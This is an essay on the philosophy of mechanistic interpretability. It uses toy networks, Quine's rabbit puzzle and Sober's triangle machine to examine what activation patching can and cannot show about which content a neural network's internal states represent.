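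Suppose instead that z = 4 × max(u₁, u₂) − 2, so that either unit is enough for the answer A. Copying one unit's value from the blue circle into the red square now changes nothing, because the other unit is still at 1. Copying one unit's value from the red square into the blue circle turns B into A. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the general rule that patches that restore a behaviour show which activations suffice for it, while patches that break it show which ones it needs. In this network, it would be a mistake to follow *PatchLens* in concluding that the relevant information was elsewhere if a patch leaves the output unchanged. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect of any component includes a part that depends on the states of the others. Units like u₁ and u₂ can look unimportant in one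 experiment and too important in another.

Two variants of patching need no source run. In ablation, the researcher removes a state's information by setting the state to zero or to its average. Some researchers use a value from another input instead, which makes ablation a form of patching. Setting u₁ to zero in the first network changes the answer for the red square to B but doesn't change the answer for the blue circle, where u₁ was already zero. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction, scaled by a strength, to the activations. Steering shows that the direction gives some control over the output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, stress that it does not show that the network itself computes with that direction, which may mix several concepts.

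### Combinations that no scene produces

The colour and shape case did not strictly need patching, because we could show the networks a blue square instead. The first network would give it u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1, as in the third row of the table, and would answer B.

Patching adds something new when it sets a combination of activations that no input can produce. If one unit tracks a figure's angles and another its sides, no drawing will set the first to three and the second to four, but a researcher can set those values directly. The units are separate parts of the network with separate outgoing weights, even if their activations always vary together across drawings. A researcher can also change a layer's activations along one direction without changing them along another at right angles to it. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes this kind of access as an advantage of studying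 neural networks rather than brains.

Suppose an image network has two units, P and Q, that are both active when a photograph shows a rabbit and both inactive otherwise. No photograph could reveal which unit leads the network to output the word "rabbit", but switching off each one in turn while the other stays on could.

There is no matching operation on the rabbit, because nobody can remove either the rabbit or its undetached parts from the field and leave the other.

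In the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation, X is a cause of Y, roughly, if some intervention that affects Y only through X would change Y while the other relevant variables stay fixed. This test makes sense only if the variables are independently fixable, meaning that each can be set to any of its values in combination with any values of the others. For two yes-or-no variables, all four combinations must be possible.

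Units P and Q meet this requirement. Photographs turn both units on or both off, and patching produces the two combinations in which only one is on. Colour and shape also meet it, since a painter can make all four figures. *A rabbit is present* and *an undetached rabbit part is present* fail it, because two of their four combinations are impossible, whatever equipment is used.

The interventionist test therefore can't determine whether P becomes active because of the rabbit as opposed to its undetached parts. Both can still count as causes if, as Woodward later suggested, we need not hold one variable fixed while testing another that is connected to it by necessity. Putting a rabbit into an empty scene activates P, but it also puts undetached rabbit parts there. Anyone hoping to identify P's content from its cause would then have two causes to choose between.

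### From vehicles to contents

Patching directly distinguishes vehicles, the internal states that carry content. It can show that state P drives the output and state Q doesn't, but it leaves open what P represents.

In the colour and shape example, the conclusion that the network answers by colour depended on two findings. The patch showed only that the answer depends on unit 1. The fact that unit 1 responds to redness came from the description of the network. With a real network, a researcher would have to discover this by tracing the weights that lead into the unit or by showing the network a blue square. For P, there is no equivalent of the blue square, so the second finding would have to come from somewhere else.

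That requires a principle about which facts give an internal state its content. Williams and colleagues list the candidates as the state's relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and other representations. They also describe work by Harding, who used philosophical criteria for content to advise researchers on which interventions to use. She criticises iterative null space projection, in which a researcher trains a probe, deletes the direction it found, and repeats until no probe succeeds. Harding argues that this can't distinguish the hypothesised content from a confounding one. A probe for "rabbit" is also a probe for "undetached rabbit part", so the procedure deletes the same directions whichever content the researcher is testing for.

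Research on whether language models have beliefs went through a similar stage. As Williams and colleagues recount, early studies trained probes that could tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and some took this to reveal the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann objected that a state only counts as a belief if it drives behaviour appropriate to its content. Marks and Tegmark then used interventions to test whether the truth-tracking states affected the model's answers. This is a real advance for beliefs about ordinary matters, but whether it helps with P depends on whether any behaviour is appropriate to rabbits and inappropriate to undetached rabbit parts. Saying "rabbit" when shown a rabbit is appropriate to both, but counting might distinguish them, because one rabbit has many parts.

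### The dormant-pathway objection

Patching can produce combinations that no scene produces, but this is also its weakness. Training never corrected the network's behaviour in those combinations, so that behaviour may be weak evidence of how the network normally works.

A change to the colour and shape network shows the problem. Give it a third unit, u₃ = max(0, u₂ − u₁), which is active only when the shape unit is on and the colour unit is off, and let

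z = 4u₂ − 4u₃ − 2

On red squares and blue circles u₃ is always zero, so z is 4u₂ − 2 and the answer follows shape. Patching u₁ from the blue circle into the red square turns on the third unit, which lowers z from 2 to −2 and changes the answer to B. Unit 1 can change the answer, but it does so through u₃, which is zero on every training picture. A researcher might still report from the patching result that the network uses colour.

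Makelov and colleagues made this objection about patches along a direction, which change a weighted combination of several units. Their toy network has three hidden units and copies its input x to the output. The hidden activations are (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the signal travels through the third unit. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

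Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and we patch along the direction that weights the first two units equally. Let v be that direction scaled to length 1. The patch multiplies v by the source's projection onto it minus the base's, and adds the result to the base activations. This changes them from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same output the source input gives. Yet the third unit, which normally carries the signal, still has the value 1. The patch used the difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive.

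Makelov and colleagues found what they took to be the same effect in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. If a sentence mentions Mary and John going shopping and then has John handing some milk to somebody, the model should finish it with "Mary", the name that is not repeated. Earlier researchers had traced this behaviour by hand and found that the model passes along a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that one block of units in layer 8 contributes little to it.

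The new experiment searched that block with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it makes the model answer as the source input would require. Patching along the direction it found cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the entire block raised the preference by 8%. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the next set of weights ignores, the preference fell by only 13.5%. Patching along a direction in the model's main stream of activations, after the same layer, reversed the average preference and flipped 74.8% of the answers, compared with 4.2% for the direction in the block. After further tests, they accepted this second direction as faithful to the model's normal computation.

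Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think these results show how networks spread information over many units, and they argue that the test for illusions also rejects good directions. In the toy network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal. But removing the portion that the output weights ignore leaves only a fifth of the patch's effect, and the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

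Wu and colleagues got 1.8 because they left the remaining vector at its reduced length. If it is scaled back to length 1, the result is 5. But the suspicious direction then gives 5 as well, because what remains of either direction points along the output weights. So the test does fail to tell the two directions apart in this network, though not for quite the reason given. Makelov and colleagues had themselves called the distinction artificial in the toy case, since rotating the hidden layer's axes makes the two directions swap roles. They think the distinction is real in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

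Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. They think that a direction that flips only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% of them right, amounts to finding nothing. They note that, by Makelov and colleagues' measure, a drop in the probability of a name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a cut of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, and that three with an effect of this size would together change the answer. The two groups' results are close. In the replication by Wu and colleagues, a trained direction flipped 70% of answers in the main stream and 4% in the block. The two groups disagree about what to call the second result and how much it matters.

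### How often patches mislead

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared natural activations with those altered by three common methods. All three methods produced activations measurably outside the normal range. The reason is geometrical. If a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one state with the second coordinate of another can give a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. If two units always agree, the natural states lie on a line, and any patch that gives the two units different values moves the network off that line.

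Such a departure can be harmless, as when the later weights multiply it by zero. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway. Whether a departure is harmless or pernicious depends on the claim being tested. In the colour and shape network, for example, the third unit's activity undermines the claim that the network answers the training pictures by colour, but supports a claim about what the network would do with a blue square.

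Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to tell the two cases apart by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, and the researchers could switch them off to see which patches had relied on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions. Measuring how far a patched state lay from the nearest natural states did not help. On one task it did worse than guessing in every model, because patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural states.

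A check further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen held every later unit within the range it has in normal runs that give the same answer, and measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. The usual score for such a detector is 1 if it ranks every misleading success above every genuine one, and 0.5 if it guesses. The check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway drove individual units outside their normal range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score dropped to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Units like P and Q fall under this harder case, because a patch gives each of them an ordinary value.

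In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model, the figure was about 30% for one kind of trained direction, which the researchers had kept away from the genuine signal. These figures are reassuring for simple patches in older models, but the check used would miss most pathways of the harder kind.

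Trained directions need more caution than simple copying. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if one splits a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the third unit raises the output by 4, the suspicious direction raises it by another 4, and the one remaining direction lowers it by 4, so patching the whole state raises it by 4.

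In one small Qwen model, distributed alignment search found a direction for a movie-review task that moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. The search rewards larger effects. When the researchers trained it to match the total effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend comparing every trained direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place.

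Controls can also come from within an experiment. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) altered a model's states at one position in its text and changed the confidence it expressed. The same alterations at the next position pushed the states about as far from normal but had a markedly different effect on confidence, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks that patching restore the behaviour, that ablation destroy it, and that the effect carry over to new examples. It still lists patching correlated variables together among the main risks.

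### When a causal claim generalises

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to say exactly which claim their evidence supports. They distinguish evidence that two things occur together, evidence that changing one changes the other, and evidence about what would have happened in a particular case if a state had been different. In a pilot study, they sorted 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half were worded in a way that could suggest a stronger kind of evidence than the method provided. In a typical example, a paper reports that patching found *the* circuit for a behaviour, when other circuits might also produce it.

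In their view, a finding carries over to new conditions if the evidence has ruled out the rival explanations that would make different predictions there. If the sentiment and topic of the texts in a study always change together, a method may recover something that tracks both, and more text of that kind won't show which one it represents. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a nearby magnet. Citing Quine, they conclude that evidence can only narrow the possibilities to a class of hypotheses that the available interactions can't distinguish.

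Patching can separate the internal states P and Q, much as a magnet can separate two kinds of filings. The comparison works less well for what P represents. The two kinds of filings differ in how they would behave near a magnet, even if nobody has one, but *a rabbit is present* and *an undetached rabbit part is present* are true in exactly the same possible scenes.

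## Triangles and trilaterals: a machine that responds to angles

A researcher who patches a network can learn that its answer depends on unit P and not on unit Q without learning what P represents. For triangles, one philosophical argument suggests that examining the mechanism can also show which property it responds to. In *Why Logically Equivalent Predicates May Pick out Different Properties*, Elliott Sober (1982) described a machine that seems to let a wire through because the wire has three angles and not because it has three sides, although every triangle has both. If he was right, a mechanism can respond to one of two necessarily coextensive properties and not to the other.

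### Sober's machine

Sober was arguing against the modal theory of properties. On this theory, two properties are the same if they must belong to exactly the same things, and two facts are the same if neither can hold without the other. "Triangle" and "trilateral" would then be two words for one property. The theory is simple, and Marshall (2022) points out in *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory* that it needs fewer facts than its rivals if all else is equal. It suits the sceptic who denies that fine content exists.

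Sober's machine contains two detectors in a row. The closed-figure detector passes a wire on if and only if the wire forms a closed, flat figure with only straight sides. The three-angle detector takes any number of straight-sided pieces of wire and passes them on if and only if they have three angles in total. A wire bent into a triangle passes through both detectors and comes out at the other end.

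1. The wire came out because it was a closed straight-sided figure with three angles.
2. It did not come out because it was a closed straight-sided figure with three sides.
3. If one fact causes something and another fact doesn't, they are two different facts.
4. If these two facts are different, then being a triangle and being a trilateral are different properties.

It follows that two properties can differ even though nothing could have one without the other, so the modal theory is false.

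Premise 3 is only the claim that a single fact can't both cause something and not cause it, and premise 4 is hard to deny, so the argument depends mainly on premises 1 and 2. Sober supports these with two principles about devices linked in series, which Marshall quotes. First, if one device responds only to property F and the next responds only to property G, the whole machine responds to the combination of F and G. Second, if the next device does not respond to some property H, where F and H are different and neither implies the other, the machine does not respond to the combination of F and H. Premises 1 and 2 follow if F is being closed and straight-sided, G is having three angles and H is having three sides.

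### Why the detector responds to angles

Unlike a triangle, an open figure can show whether the three-angle detector responds to angles or sides. If someone puts a wire shaped like a W, with four straight strokes and three angles, directly into the detector, it comes out. A wire shaped like an N, with three strokes and two angles, stays in. A three-side detector would do the opposite. Marshall adds the case of three separate wires, each bent once, which together have six straight segments and three angles. The detector passes them.

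An open zigzag has one fewer angle than it has sides. In a closed figure the two numbers are equal, because each corner joins two sides and each side runs between two corners. The closed-figure detector therefore removes exactly the wires that would show whether the three-angle detector responds to angles or sides, so no one could learn which the complete machine uses just by watching wires go in and come out.

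Changing the wire between the detectors shows that the machine responds to angles rather than sides. Suppose the triangle has passed the closed-figure detector, and someone then cuts it open at one corner. The wire now has three sides and two angles, and it stays in the three-angle detector. If the person also bends one side, the wire has four sides and three angles, and it comes out.

### The machine as a network

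A small image network can work the same way. Each drawing it receives shows one line made of straight strokes. Unit c is 1 if the line is closed and 0 if it is open, unit a is the number of angles, and unit s is the number of sides. The output o is 1 when c = 1 and a = 3, and otherwise 0. Ordinary units can compute this. The quantity

b = max(0, a − 2) − 2 max(0, a − 3) + max(0, a − 4)

is 1 when a is 3 and 0 for every other whole number, and o = max(0, c + b − 1) is 1 only when c and b are both 1. Unit s feeds a different output, which reports the number of sides, so it is not idle.

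On closed figures, a and s are always equal. A researcher can make them differ by patching the value 4 from a run on a square into one of them.

| Run | c | a | s | Output o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Triangle, a changed from 3 to 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Triangle, s changed from 3 to 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Square | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Letter W | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Letter W, c changed from 0 to 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

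The output depends on a and not on s. The dormant-pathway objection does not apply here, because every unit on the way to o has the value it has in an ordinary run on a square when a is 4 and c is 1, and keeps its value for a triangle when only s changes.

The combination c = 1, a = 3, s = 4 occurs twice in the table, but no drawing produces it, since a closed figure can't have three angles and four sides. The patch might be taken to show that the network would respond to the angles of such a figure, but claims about what would happen if something impossible were the case are controversial. On the standard account, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the possible situations most like ours in which A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such situations, and every statement of this form is automatically true. "The network would answer 1" and "the network would answer 0"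 would then both be true of the impossible figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives a reason to doubt that account. A Platonic solid can have at most 20 faces, but it still seems true that a piece of steel shaped like a 36-faced Platonic solid would have more faces than a 12-faced piece, and false that it would have fewer.

Even if such statements can be false, the patch gives no new evidence for the one about the impossible figure. To draw a conclusion from the patch about a figure with three angles and four sides, the researcher has to assume that a would count its angles and s its sides. As with the colour and shape units, evidence for what the units track has to come from elsewhere. Here it comes from drawings such as the W.

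### Marshall's objections

Marshall accepts this description of the detectors, but he objects to inferring from it premises 1 and 2, which are about the machine as a whole.

Part of the problem is that the premises leave out the time. Suppose the wire is in the closed-figure detector at time t₁, is in the three-angle detector at t₂, and leaves the machine at t₃. If this all happened last week, the wire being a triangle today has no effect on the outcome. So Premise 1 must be about the wire's shape at t₁ or t₂.

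At t₂, premise 1 is false. The wire has already passed the closed-figure detector, and the three-angle detector lets it out because it has three angles. It is also closed, but that no longer matters. If the wire were blue, it would be just as wrong to say that it came out because it had three angles and was blue.

Sober could try a mixed version, in which the cause is that the wire was closed at t₁ and had three angles at t₂. But the modal theory is consistent with this being different from having been closed at t₁ and having three sides at t₂, because one can hold without the other, as with the wire that someone snips and bends between the detectors.

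That leaves t₁. The wire gets into the three-angle detector at t₂ because it is closed and straight-sided at t₁, and it has three angles at t₂ partly because it has three angles at t₁. Its being in the detector and its having three angles at t₂ together cause it to come out at t₃. Philosophers dispute whether the causes of a cause are always causes of its effects, but in a simple case like this they plausibly are. So the wire's being closed and straight-sided at t₁ and its having three angles at t₁ jointly cause the output.

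This conclusion is about two facts that work together, but premise 1 is about a single fact, that the wire was a closed straight-sided figure with three angles. If two clerks each turn a key and a safe opens, the two turnings jointly caused it to open, but that does not settle whether a single combined fact, that both keys turned, also caused it. Sober's argument needs the combined fact to be a cause. Having three angles and having three sides are not necessarily coextensive, as the W shows, so the modal theory already counts them as different properties. They become inseparable only when each is combined with being closed and straight-sided.

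Marshall argues that the combined fact did not cause the output. It did not put the wire into the three-angle detector, because closed, straight sides were enough for that and the number of angles was irrelevant. It also did not cause the wire to have three angles at t₂. The wire had three angles at t₂ because it had three at t₁, and whether it was closed was irrelevant. Every causal route to the output passes through one of these steps, so the combined fact is on none of them.

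This relies on a principle of causal exclusion, under which only one set of facts at any given time can be the complete cause of an effect. The exception is an effect with two independent causes, as when lightning strikes a house just as a lit match sets fire to the garbage. The separate facts about the wire already belong to the complete cause, and adding the combined fact would be superfluous. If the principle is right, premise 1 is false.

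Marshall doesn't regard this as decisive, because many philosophers reject exclusion. Some think that anything without which an effect would not have happened is one of its causes. Others think that when two facts jointly cause something, their conjunction (the single fact that both hold) also causes it, along a further route that the original route generates. Both groups can keep premise 1. Marshall's last objection is that they can't also justify premise 2.

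By the principle about conjunctions, premise 1 is true, because the wire's being closed and straight-sided and its having three angles jointly caused the output, so their conjunction caused it. Someone who accepts the principle may defend premise 2 by saying that nothing in the description of the machine implies a causal role for being closed with three sides, and that we shouldn't add one without need. This defence works only for people who have already rejected the modal theory. On that theory, the fact that the wire is a closed straight-sided figure with three sides is that same conjunction, so the principle gives it a causal role too.

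A stronger principle, running in the opposite direction, would help. It says that if a conjunction of two facts causes something, the two facts jointly cause it. Being closed and straight-sided and having three sides did not jointly cause the output, so their conjunction would not have caused it either. But this principle already conflicts with the modal theory. On that theory, the fact that Suzy threw a rock is the same as the fact that she threw a rock and either threw one or didn't, because neither can hold without the other. If her throw broke a window, the principle implies that her either throwing a rock or not throwing one helped to break it, which is absurd. Anyone entitled to this principle could therefore refute the modal theory without Sober's detectors.

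Marshall also sees no good reason to believe the stronger principle. He argues that ordinary English doesn't support it, even though "because A and B" seems to mean "because A and because B". Such phrases are ambiguous, he says, and the principle doesn't follow on either reading of "because". Similarly, "Jane wants to go swimming and go hiking" can report one wish for a combined outing or two separate wishes. Sober's own principle about a device that does not respond to H has the same two faults.

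The other way to keep premise 1 is to say that the output depended on the wire being a closed straight-sided figure with three angles. If the wire had not been one at t₁, one of the detectors would have stopped it. But the same is true of being a closed straight-sided figure with three sides, so the test that supports premise 1 contradicts premise 2.

Marshall also considers variants of the machine. The toy network resembles one in which both detectors act at the same moment, since c and a belong to the same layer. He finds that this variant faces the same objections as the version about t₁.

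### Causes that make a difference

The dependence test also fails for other necessarily coextensive properties. Clarke (2019) proves in *The Correlation Argument for Reductionism* that such properties have all the same causes and effects if a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect.

One version of the proof treats causes as earlier events that raise the probability of later ones. Let T be the event that the wire is a triangle, L the event that it is a trilateral, and E any later event. T can't occur without L or L without T, so each of those combinations has probability zero. It follows that P(T) = P(L) and P(E and T) = P(E and L). T raises the probability of E exactly when

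P(E and T) > P(E) × P(T)

and replacing T by L changes neither side. So T causes E if and only if L does. The same steps show that T and L have the same causes. Clarke gives a second proof for the view that an effect would not have occurred without its cause. He notes that the rules for conditionals it relies on hold in the interventionist theory too. Both definitions of a cause are crude, as Clarke admits, but he thinks that the proof can be adapted to better ones.

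Given Clarke's result, a supporter of Sober has to say that being a triangle can have effects that being a trilateral lacks because a cause does more than make a difference, for example by figuring in the mechanism under one description and not the other. Clarke warns that denying that causes are difference-makers makes it a mystery how we find out about causes. The warning applies especially to interpretability researchers, because patching is a way of finding out what makes a difference and so cannot provide evidence for a kind of causation that goes beyond that.

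### What survives for the components

Marshall's case against the argument about the whole machine is strong, but it doesn't affect the claims about the detectors. He himself says that both supporters and opponents of the modal theory should deny that the wire's being closed and its having three sides jointly caused the output. On any view, a wire's having three angles is a distinct fact from its having three sides, and the three-angle detector responds to the angles.

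Evidence for this has to come from the three-angle detector by itself. Applying the dependence test to the whole machine makes even the claim about the component look doubtful. If the wire had not had three sides at t₁, it would have been either open or closed with a different number of angles, and the machine would have stopped it in both cases. By that test, the three sides were a cause of the output. The W-shaped wire and the snipped triangle show why this result is misleading. Without the closed-figure detector, the number of sides can change while the three-angle detector still passes the wire.

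The same goes for the network. Drawings of open figures show that a follows the number of angles and s the number of sides, and the patches show that o depends on a. Together, these results establish that the network identifies triangles by counting angles, which no record of its answers to closed figures could have shown. It doesn't follow that o represents *triangle* rather than *trilateral*.

Someone who believes in fine content might argue that it does follow, because o inherits its content from the units that produce it. Theories of structured meaning, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly hold that two sentences that are true in the same possible situations can differ in meaning because of how they are built. On such a view, o would mean *closed, with three angles*, and a similar output in a network that computed it from c and s would mean *closed, with three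 sides*.

Suppose we build that other network and give both networks identical later layers, which receive only the value of o. For any closed figure, copying o from one network into the other will change nothing downstream, because the two values are always equal. The two outputs have the same content if content depends on what the later layers do with o, but their contents may differ if content depends on where the value came from. No intervention on o can decide between these theories of content, because both predict the same result for every such intervention.

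Structured meanings also face an objection that the encyclopedia traces to Cresswell and Stalnaker. Add a unit n = 1 − o, which is active for every figure that is not a triangle. If the content of n is simply whatever is true exactly when the content of o is false, then n has the same content whether o means *triangle* or *trilateral*. A further unit that reverses n would also have a single content. Since reversing twice brings us back to o, *triangle* and *trilateral* must have been the same content all along. A defender has to deny that only one content is true exactly when a given content is false. This position is tenable, but the defender must then explain what "not" means.

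### Ears, attachment and outlines

Two networks could also recognise rabbits in different ways. Suppose that all their photographs show either a whole animal, with nothing hidden, or a detached piece of one. In the ear network, unit e is active when a rabbit's ear is in view, attached or not, and unit j is active when the ear is attached to the rest of the body. The network reports a rabbit when both are active. In the outline network, unit h is active when the silhouette of a whole rabbit is in view, and the network reports a rabbit when h is active. To make the comparison fair, suppose also that both networks contain all three units and differ only in which units affect the output.

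| Change made while the network sees a rabbit | Ear network | Outline network |
|---|---|---|
| None | reports a rabbit | reports a rabbit |
| Unit e set to 0 | no report | reports a rabbit |
| Unit j set to 0 | no report | reports a rabbit |
| Unit h set to 0 | reports a rabbit | no report |

The patches distinguish the two mechanisms, and would do so even if the networks agreed on every photograph. In practice the networks probably wouldn't agree. The ear network would fail on a rabbit with its ears behind a log, so ordinary photographs would be enough to distinguish the two. Those photographs would show whether a network needs to see an ear or an outline, which are visible features that can occur separately.

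The ear corresponds to the three angles, and a severed ear on a table corresponds to the W. The severed ear activates e but not j, which shows that e represents ears and not rabbits. One might extend the analogy and conclude that the ear network's output represents undetached rabbit parts, because that network finds a part and checks that it is attached, whereas the outline network's output represents rabbits.

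This step fails because any system, not just a network, can detect one thing by means of another. A birdwatcher who hears a song and writes down "nightingale" has recorded a bird, not a song. Likewise, the ear network may be using ears to find rabbits or to find undetached rabbit parts, and its mechanism is consistent with both.

Unit j also differs from the closed-figure detector, because we can say what makes a figure closed without mentioning triangles. If j checked only that the ear was joined to some body, it would also be active for a rabbit's ear sewn onto a dog, where there is neither a rabbit nor an undetached part of one. To exclude the dog, j has to respond to whether the rest of the body is a rabbit's. The ear network therefore doesn't build *undetached rabbit part* from simpler pieces that leave rabbits out, and it could equally be described as detecting whether an ear belongs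 to a rabbit.

The outline network has the same problem, as one of Marshall's variants of Sober's machine shows. A circle can be described as a closed figure whose points all lie at the same distance from a centre, or as a closed figure with the same curvature everywhere. Marshall describes a machine that places a rod inside a wire figure, fixes one end, extends the rod until it touches the wire, and turns it through a full circle. If the rod touches the wire all the way round without moving it, the machine outputs the wire. A wire would fail this test if its distance from the fixed end varied, and also if its curvature varied, so Marshall sees no ground for saying that the machine measures one and not the other.

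The same problem arises with a rabbit's silhouette, which is the edge of a rabbit and also the edge of all the rabbit's parts, still joined. A single detector of outlines gives no reason to choose between the two. Marshall generalises this into a dilemma. A machine with several detectors for different aspects of its input, like Sober's, faces the objections about joint causes and exclusion, while a machine with a single detector doesn't even seem to respond to one of two inseparable facts rather than the other. He illustrates the dilemma with another circle machine, which measures the curvature at every point and compares the results. The separate curvature readings jointly cause the output, and the claim that the single fact of constant curvature also causes it is as disputable as premise 1. The ear network is the first kind of machine, and the outline network is the second.

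The patches may therefore reveal a difference in how the two networks represent the same thing. Philosophers call this a difference in mode of presentation, the way a content is given to whoever grasps it. In the encyclopedia's example, a neighbour called Mike turns out to be Jack the Ripper. "Mike is Mike" and "Mike is Jack the Ripper" are then both necessarily true, but only the second tells us something new. Marshall applies the idea to triangles. Someone might accept that a wire is a closed figure with three angles but doubt that it has three sides, and one explanation is that a single fact has been presented in two ways. He adds that if facts are more like pictures than sentences, there no longer seem to be two facts, because any picture of a wire as a closed straight-sided figure with three angles also shows it with three sides.

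Differences in presentation can affect behaviour, so an effect on a network's output doesn't prove a difference in what the network represents. People are more likely to apply for a job if they hear that they have a 40% chance of success than if they hear that they have a 60% chance of failure, even though the two statements are necessarily equivalent. A network might have one unit for success and another for failure, with different weights leading out of them. Patching would measure the units' separate effects, but it would not show whether they had two contents or one content in two forms.

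The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposes an explanation of such cases that needs no fine content: people who fail to see that two sentences are necessarily equivalent don't fully know which contents the sentences express. The encyclopedia objects that a mathematician can understand every word of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and still wonder whether it is true. This is a good objection to Stalnaker's account of mathematicians, but its implications for the triangle network are less clear, because the network doesn't wonder about anything. The case for fine content rests mostly on what thinkers can believe, doubt and find out, so a network that only outputs 1 or 0 provides little support for it.

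Some philosophers count the mode of presentation as part of a thought's content. On their view, and on the definition of fine content used here, the patches separate *closed, with three angles* from *closed, with three sides*, provided that o inherits its mode of presentation from c and a. Philosophers who keep presentation and content apart will say that the patches show only how the network reaches its answer. For triangles, this may be a dispute about what to count as content, since the figure with three angles is also the figure with three sides.

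The rabbit case raises a further question, because a rabbit and its ear are different objects, not one object described in two ways. Even if we treat *a rabbit is present* and *an undetached rabbit part is present* as two ways of presenting one fact about a scene, we still don't know which objects, if any, the network's states apply to. The outputs of the ear network and the outline network don't help, because each is only a yes or no about a whole photograph, like Quine's one-word sentence.

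## Counting, sameness and persistence as tests of content

To find out whether a state applies to rabbits, their parts or their stages, a researcher needs a task in which the three give different results. Counting looks like such a task, because two rabbits have far more than two parts and each goes through many stages in a minute. Following a rabbit over time also looks promising, because a rabbit that hops behind a log and out again is still the same rabbit, but its present stage is a new one.

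The proposal is to examine a state's downstream role, or how later layers use it. If later layers use the state to add one to a count for each animal and to treat an animal as the same one when it reappears, it is natural to say that the state represents a rabbit. Patching can test whether later layers use the state in these ways.

### Two rabbits with four dots each

"How many parts does a rabbit have?" has no answer until someone says what counts as a part. An ear is a part, and so are the tip of the ear and the front half of the animal. Suppose someone paints a dot on four parts of each rabbit (both ears, the nose and the tail) and only dotted parts count. Two rabbits then have eight parts between them.

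Consider a small image network whose pictures show either one rabbit on the left or one on the left and one on the right. Units p₁ to p₄ respond to the dots on the left, and p₅ to p₈ to the dots on the right. Each is 1 when its dot is visible and 0 otherwise. The next layer computes

r₁ = min(1, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄)

r₂ = min(1, p₅ + p₆ + p₇ + p₈)

so r₂ is 1 as long as at least one dot is visible on the right. The network has two outputs, A = r₁ + r₂ and B = p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈. With two rabbits in view, A is 2 and B is 8.

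A researcher who doesn't know these formulas can copy the value of r₂ from a run on a one-rabbit picture into a run on a two-rabbit picture, or the other way round. Some count should then move between 1 and 2 if r₂ stands for one rabbit, or between 4 and 8 if it stands for four parts.

| Run | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Two rabbits | 2 | 8 |
| Two rabbits, r₂ from the one-rabbit run | 1 | 8 |
| Two rabbits, p₈ from the one-rabbit run | 2 | 7 |
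| Two rabbits, p₅ to p₈ from the one-rabbit run | 1 | 4 |
| One rabbit | 1 | 4 |
| One rabbit, r₂ from the two-rabbit run | 2 | 4 |
| One rabbit, p₅ to p₈ from the two-rabbit run | 2 | 8 |

These figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured. r₂ adds one to A for the whole animal and leaves B unchanged, while p₈ adds one to B for a single dot. A yes-or-no report could not have shown this difference, which rules out the idea that r₂ stands for the rabbit's nose or any other single dotted part.

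In a real network, the result would need more careful interpretation. Suppose a network has no part units and calculates the number of dots as 4 × (r₁ + r₂). Patching r₂ then changes the dot count from 8 to 4, although r₂ may well stand for a rabbit. Covering one dot with mud exposes the shortcut, since the right answer is now 7 and the network still gives 8. The amount of fur in the picture also usually goes up with the number of rabbits, so a state that tracks fur could pass for one that tracks rabbits. A picture of one large rabbit that fills as much of the frame as two small ones would distinguish the two.

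The table's result for copying r₂ alone into the one-rabbit run is open to some doubt, because r₂ is then on while all the part units that normally produce it are off. No picture produces this combination, so the dormant-pathway objection could apply in a larger network. Copying p₅ to p₈ together avoids the problem, because every unit then has the value it takes for a real pair of rabbits.

### The same rabbit a moment later

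Counting stages also requires a convention. Suppose a film has ten frames, and we count one stage for each frame in which a rabbit is visible. A rabbit crosses the lawn, is hidden behind a log in frames 5 and 6, and comes out in frame 7. The film shows one rabbit and eight stages.

Suppose a network keeps a running total of the different rabbits it has seen. For each frame t with a visible animal, a unit mₜ is 1 if the animal is new and 0 if the network has already counted it. The total is the sum of the mₜ. In this film, m₁ is 1 and all the others are 0, so the total is 1.

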